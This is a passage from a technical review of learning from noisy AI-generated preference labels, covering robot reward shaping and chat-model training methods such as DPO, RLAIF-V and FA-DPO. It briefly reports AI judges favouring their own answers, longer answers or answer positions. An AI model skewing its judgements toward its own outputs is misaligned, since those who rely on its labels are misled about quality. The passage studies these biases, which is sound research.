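PrefVLM reduced the need for human labels more when LIV had already adapted to a related task. After learning to close a door, PrefVLM needed 500 human labels to close a drawer as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000. 500 labels were also enough for it to open a window after it had learned to close one.

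*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extends the same research group's method to eight tasks and names it ROVED. The paper reports that ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many accurate labels on most tasks. The reduction was 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for Sweep Into and 80% for opening a drawer. When ROVED had already learned a related task, it needed 75% to 90% fewer labels, and in one case 2,500 labels worked as well as 25,000.

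A scripted teacher probably provided most of these labels, since five runs with 25,000 labels each would need 125,000. If so, the savings apply to a second labeller that makes no mistakes. People are less reliable, especially on pairs that look alike.

ROVED can also use a large vision-language model, such as Gemini-1.5-Pro, as the more accurate labeller. With Gemini, it matched or beat RL-VLM-F on a few tasks using 10,000 Gemini queries instead of 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query, so making 10,000 fewer queries would save almost 14 hours if they ran one after another. LIV took less than 0.009 seconds per query, so it could label 30,000 pairs in under five minutes.

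Using Gemini avoids human work but removes the independent check that people would provide. If Gemini is inaccurate on the same pairs as LIV, querying it about the doubtful ones may produce more confident mistakes.

The filter can also miss errors that both LIV and the reward model make. Suppose LIV always prefers images in which the ball has disappeared behind the goal. Once the reward model learns that preference, the filter treats those labels as correct and does not send them to a person. ROVED reduces this risk by first collecting 250 accurate labels, which give the reward model a better start. But those labels come from early behaviour and might not cover situations that appear only later. Sending people a few random pairs as well as the doubtful ones would help to detect such errors.

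Continued adaptation was important for a similar reason. Success rose at first and then fell when Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues left LIV unchanged, and also when LIV adapted to the accurate labels but didn't learn to predict the robot's actions. Most of the accurate labels describe an unskilled policy, so they become less relevant as the policy improves.

### Let wrong labels cost time instead of changing the goal

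All the methods above use the labels to define what the policy should do. Müller and Kudenko's VLM-PBRS uses them only to help the agent find a reward that already exists, such as one point for every step in which the drawer is open.

The method is a form of potential-based reward shaping. A potential Φ(s) is an estimate of how promising situation s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward R plus an extra reward F:

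$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising situation usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Everything between the start and the end cancels. For three steps, the sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]$$

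in which γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the end of every episode is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the extra reward lowers every policy's return from that start by the same amount. The policy with the highest true return is still the best one, however wrong the potential is.

Suppose the teacher mistakes a ball hidden behind the goal for one that has gone in, and the potential is 0.2 when the ball is in front of the goal and 0.8 when it is hidden. With γ = 0.99, hitting the ball behind the goal gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.2, or about 0.59. Each further step with the ball there gives −0.008, and the final step, when the potential drops to zero, gives −0.8. After discounting, the total is exactly −0.2, the same as for an episode in which the ball never moves.

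If the program used the same values directly as rewards, the agent would receive 0.8 at every step for leaving the ball behind the goal, which would encourage it to keep missing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lack this form. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The method of Lin and colleagues also rewards changes in a learned score, but Müller and Kudenko point out that it departs from the potential-based form and can therefore lead to a worse policy.

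Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting with the potential as an initial guess about future returns. A wrong potential therefore misleads the agent at first, but experience of the true reward can correct the guess.

VLM-PBRS gets its potential from a reward model trained on preference labels, much as in RL-VLM-F. It converts the reward model's output to a number between 0 and 0.9, so the potential is always below the reward of 1 for success. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes as new labels arrive. After each update, the program recomputes the shaping rewards for stored experience.

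### What happens when the labels are wrong

Müller and Kudenko tested how label errors affect reinforcement learning on a door-opening task by replacing the vision-language model with a program of known accuracy. They tried accuracies from 0 to 1 and trained 20 policies at each level, many more than most of these studies did.

More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear improvements starting at an accuracy of 0.6. Below 0.5, the potential encouraged the agent to move away from the goal, and the agent usually did worse at first than one with only the true reward. But even when every label was wrong, the agent learned to open the door.

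Surprisingly, the agent trained with completely wrong labels eventually did better than the agent without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong potential may have encouraged more exploration. Agents without shaping often never reached the goal by chance, so almost any incentive to try different movements could have helped. Extra exploration may also explain some of the benefit at higher label accuracies.

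All the errors in this test were random flips. The guarantee also covers other kinds of error, because it applies to any potential. But it doesn't limit how long errors can delay learning. A potential that repeatedly sends the ball where the arm can't reach it could delay learning far longer than one with random errors.

Müller and Kudenko also compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, using labels from small open-weight models for both. To make the comparison fair, they added the true reward to RL-VLM-F's learned reward.

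RL-VLM-F and VLM-PBRS gave similar improvements on opening a window and a microwave. On pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, RL-VLM-F's learned reward interfered with the true reward and led to poor policies, while VLM-PBRS learned faster than an agent without shaping. On the button task, where only 59.4% of Ovis2's labels were right, VLM-PBRS also beat a detailed hand-written reward, which wasn't potential-based and sometimes led to a worse policy.

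On the drawer and door tasks, where Ovis2's labels were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the true reward alone, whereas RL-VLM-F did worse. Learning was slower and less reliable in the simulated kitchen than on the Meta-World tasks.

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, but training may stop long before finding it. If the agent never reaches the goal, the true reward is always zero and can't correct a misleading potential. Better labels still matter, especially on long tasks that an agent is unlikely to complete by accident.

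VLM-PBRS also needs a reliable way to detect success, which is often much easier than writing a reward for partial progress. A switch could detect when a drawer is fully open, and in Wu and colleagues' robot experiments, the person who reset the object after each episode could have recorded whether the robot had succeeded. But a natural walking style has no obvious success signal, and neither does a backflip unless someone judges every attempt. Without a true reward, the shaping rewards give every policy the same return from a given starting state, so the labels can't determine which policy is best.

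## Does the same noise matter when the learner is a language model?

Training a chat model usually involves no true reward like the one that corrects wrong labels in VLM-PBRS, because no program can measure how helpful an answer is. The training therefore depends on the labels, as it did when the robot learned to backflip.

The policy here is the chat model itself. The situation is the user's request, called the prompt, and the action is a whole written answer. In the older method, which Constitutional AI used, a reward model learns from a labelling model's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. The objective normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

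$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward and π_ref is the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model being trained differ from those of π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### Training directly on the labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

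$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

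$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The label marks y_w as preferred to y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between them into a probability. The chat model serves as its own reward model, so a wrong label changes the policy directly, as in PLARE.

However, a wrong label has less influence at the start than in the earlier robot examples. Before training, the model is identical to π_ref, so every gap is zero, and right and wrong labels push equally hard. A wrong label pushes seven times as hard as a right one only once the gap reaches 2. If β is 0.1, this requires the preferred answer to become about 500 million times more likely relative to the other. Over 200 tokens, that is a relative increase of only about 10.5% per token, but a short training run may still stop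 before many pairs reach that gap.

### Datasets labelled by GPT-4

The dependence on strong proprietary models is even clearer for text than for robots. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a large public dataset covering 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, with a written standard for each score, and had to give its reasons.

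One common version, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), turns the scores into preferences by labeling the answer with the highest overall score as preferred and a randomly chosen one of the other three as rejected. If the two answers' scores are almost equal, the label is little better than a random guess.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on GPT-4's scores and compared its preferences with people's choices in four other datasets. The two agreed 66.8% of the time on average, and 71.0% when the training data also included some human labels. These figures don't measure GPT-4's own accuracy, because the reward model adds errors and people also disagree with each other.

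Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, applied the same approach to questions about images. GPT-4V labelled answers to 82,400 prompts for about $330, or $0.004 per prompt. In a check of 200 pairs, it agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Some of the remaining 24% must therefore be differences of opinion. In robot experiments, the environment's reward shows which label is correct in such cases, but these image questions have no equivalent reference.

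GPT-4V also scored its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. Li, Xie and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign of its ability, but the score could partly reflect a bias towards its own answers.

### An open-weight labeller that checks one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, tried to remove the proprietary labeller. They wanted to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture. Their method makes the labeller's job easier:

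1. The chat model writes several answers to the same question about an image, with the same settings, so that the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The open-weight model LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, looks at the image and answers the questions.
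4. The program prefers the answer with fewer rejected claims.
5. The chat model trains on these preferences with DPO, then writes new answers for the next round.

The table compares sets of labels of the same size. "Agreement" is the share of pairs in which people found the preferred answer at least as good as the other. The last column gives the share of the trained model's image descriptions that mention an object not in the image. Before training, this share was 54.5%.

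| Labels | Agreement | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V's, from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Open-weight model, scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Open-weight model, checking claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller open-weight model (12B), checking claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |

Changing the question mattered more than changing the model. Wu and colleagues likewise got much better labels from open-weight models by rewriting the prompt. The agreement figures are higher than VLFeedback's 76% partly because ties count as agreement.

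The comparison with GPT-4V tests the labeller less directly, because VLFeedback's answers came from other models. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones written by people. This made the labels more accurate but raised hallucination from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect the model learned superficial differences in style. Some of the open-weight labeller's advantage may therefore come from the choice of answers rather than from its labels.

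After four rounds, the chat model hallucinated objects in 10.5% of descriptions, compared with 12.6% for its labeller. Another model, OmniLMM, labelled its own answers, and its rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. Collecting the labels for each model took about two days on eight A100 GPUs.

This is good evidence that a labeller doesn't have to be proprietary, or even stronger than the model it teaches. But the method works because a statement about a picture can be split into claims and each one checked. Splitting a joke or a piece of advice this way would miss most of what makes it good. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the self-labelled OmniLMM beat GPT-4V 58.1% of the time on trustworthiness but only 28.3% on overall quality.

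### Estimating noise without a true reward

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

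Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that contradict a classifier's confident predictions, flagged 5,957 of 97,816 samples from UltraFeedback. In its standard method, the classifier predicts each label after training on other examples. Cleanlab flags a label if, for example, the classifier is confident that an answer is good but the answer is labeled bad.

The result measures how well the labels fit a pattern, which may be the wrong one. If GPT-4 consistently overrated confident-sounding answers, the classifier would learn to do the same, and Cleanlab would flag the few labels that didn't fit. The teacher that mistook every hidden ball for a goal would also look almost noiseless on this test. So the 6% doesn't show that GPT-4 is more accurate than Gemini, which was wrong on about 18% of robot pairs when checked against the true reward.

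The 39% estimate may not concern comparisons. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues label an answer good or bad by whether its score is above a cut-off, but a clearly good answer can still lose to a better one. They probably treated each answer separately in HH-RLHF too, because their sample count is exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons. A classifier that sees only one answer often can't tell whether it won, which would inflate the estimate.

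Close scores suggest a larger problem in UltraFeedback. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed the pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.5, nearly a third of the total, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. Many of the removed labels may be right, and the wrong ones probably do little harm.

### How many random flips can DPO tolerate?

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives a limit for DPO and two related losses. The proof covers a much simpler problem than writing an answer, with only two possible responses, each a single token. Prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, one for each correct response. Each label flips with the same probability, and training stops before the loss has changed much.

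If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly even when the flip rate is only a little below one half. More labels let the rate come closer to one half. The share of pairs ranked wrongly is then at most a constant times

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and γ measures how tight the clusters are. With 512 dimensions and γ = 1, this factor is about 10⁻¹⁵. With γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. The same factor applied to near ties in the Bradley-Terry model.

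Im and Li then trained the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about a model's attitudes, one about a wish to remove safety precautions and one about acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate. The clusters were much further apart for acausal trade, and accuracy on that set held up at higher flip rates. A smaller model separated the clusters less well on both sets and was less robust, so the harm done by the same labels can depend on the model being trained.

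They suggest that the theorem also holds when error rates vary between examples, if the average rate is used. This seems too optimistic if the errors depend on the content of the examples. The three robot teachers each had an average error rate of 20%, but one of them taught the policy to miss the goal.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. With DPO, the model won 60.3% of comparisons when no labels were flipped, 58.3% with 20% flipped and 55.5% with 40% flipped. With a sigmoid loss, which resists random flips in the same way as the mean absolute error, it won 63.3%, 63.5% and 60.7%.

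This is a small loss compared with PEBBLE's on the button-pressing task. But random flips can harm language models more than this. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which found that adding 10 percentage points of noise could lower the win rate by 30%.

### Errors that depend on the example

Xu and colleagues designed a loss called FA-DPO for errors that are more likely on some pairs than others. A small model estimates the probability ε that each label is flipped. It looks at the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the chat model's implicit rewards are. If p is the chat model's probability for the labelled preference, the loss is

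$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Li, Kethireddy and Das used this formula for feature-dependent noise to produce errors, but here it is used to correct them. At a reward gap of 2, a wrong label normally affects training with a strength of 0.88 and a right one with a strength of 0.12. If ε is 0.2 for both, these fall to about 0.23 and 0.09. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that it affects training in the opposite direction.

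To test the loss, Xu and colleagues flipped the pairs that another small model scored as most likely to be wrong. In the table, accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate compares its answers with those of the same model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers for the small model Pythia-1B, and GPT-4o judged them for the other models.

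| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | DPO: accuracy, win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2%, 67.0% | 73.1%, 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9%, 64.4% | 70.8%, 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9%, 87.0% | 99.6%, 88.7% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 10% | 93.5%, 34.1% | 99.2%, 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0%, 56.1% | 78.9%, 68.5% |
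| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1%, 35.4% | 78.5%, 59.0% |

A model's accuracy at ranking pairs doesn't always predict its win rate. After DPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia ranked pairs hardly better than chance but wrote better answers than before. After DPO on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a large difference between preferred and rejected answers, it ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly but wrote worse answers than before. Im and Li's results concern only ranking, so they can't show whether a model's answers would improve.

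FA-DPO did much better in these tests, but they favoured it because the artificial flips depended on the kind of features it was designed to use. Its theoretical guarantee also requires correct estimates of the flip probabilities, and learning those requires a chat model that already ranks pairs well. A warm-up period helps, as it did for RIME. Under one training schedule on HH_Golden, the win rate was 82.9% with the warm-up and 53.2% without it.

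FA-DPO didn't raise the win rate on the original UltraFeedback labels. Either GPT-4's real errors do little harm in this setting or the method can't detect them.

### Why a chat model may need less from its labels

A robot starts with random movements and has to learn what counts as success, whereas a chat model can already write a reasonable answer and the labels only have to shift it towards its better ones. If half the labels are wrong at random, the right and wrong labels cancel out and leave the model roughly where it began. But errors that follow a pattern can still do harm even if the model stays near its starting point, as the Mistral and HH_Golden results show.

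Chat training also usually gives one reward to a whole answer, whereas a robot collects rewards at every step. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, under the objective with the KL penalty, a reward that ranks all answers correctly is enough to improve on the starting model, even if the gaps between rewards are the wrong size.

In the earlier example, label errors shrank the true rewards of 5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C to 1.57, 0.43 and 0, and the robot chose the worse plan. Suppose A, B and C are instead three answers that a chat model gives equally often before training, so its average true reward is 2. With β = 1, training on the shrunken rewards makes the model give A 65% of the time and B 21%, which raises the average to about 3.5. Accurate rewards would raise it to 4.9, so the errors reduce the improvement from training but don't make the model worse than it was before.

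DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't fill the next batch with cases that the judge gets wrong. But there are also no new labels to correct the policy's mistakes. RLAIF-V collects new answers in each round, so both effects are possible.

### Length, position and favourite authors

Models that judge text can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, its length or its author. Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Nishimori and colleagues show that if errors depend only on whether the better answer comes first or second, shuffling the pairs turns them into uniform noise. Shuffling wouldn't help much with their example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, because that preference follows the answer to its new position. RLAIF-V checks each answer separately, so there are no positions to compare. UltraFeedback puts four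 answers in one prompt, which may make the scores more consistent but also means the order of the answers could affect them.

Length is a harder case because longer answers are often better, so a judge can easily give length too much credit. Li, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4V's labels with simple rules based on length or authorship. GPT-4V's labels raised a model's score on a test of visual perception from 1,439 to 1,540. Always labelling the longest answer as best lowered the score to 1,334, and always labelling GPT-4V's own answer as best lowered it to 1,210. GPT-4V's judgements therefore contained useful information beyond length and authorship, although both may still have biased them.

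RLAIF-V has the opposite bias, towards short answers, because it counts rejected claims and an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Yu and colleagues removed pairs with very short preferred answers until the average lengths of the two answers differed by less than one word. The paper's supplement reports that scoring answers by the proportion of claims rejected, instead of the number, lowered agreement with people from 96.7% to 83.3%.

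The same biases can distort the evaluation, because a model often judges the final answers too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), training on UltraFeedback's original answer pairs raised a model's score by 0.072 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the winner. The gains were 0.037 on mathematics problems and 0.039 on a test of truthfulness, and the score for following exact instructions didn't improve. The larger gain may be real, since the dataset is meant to improve chat, but a bias shared by the labeller and the evaluator would produce the same pattern. People can provide a more independent check. In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation of 146 responses, OmniLMM, trained on its own labels, hallucinated in 35.6% and GPT-4V in 45.9%.
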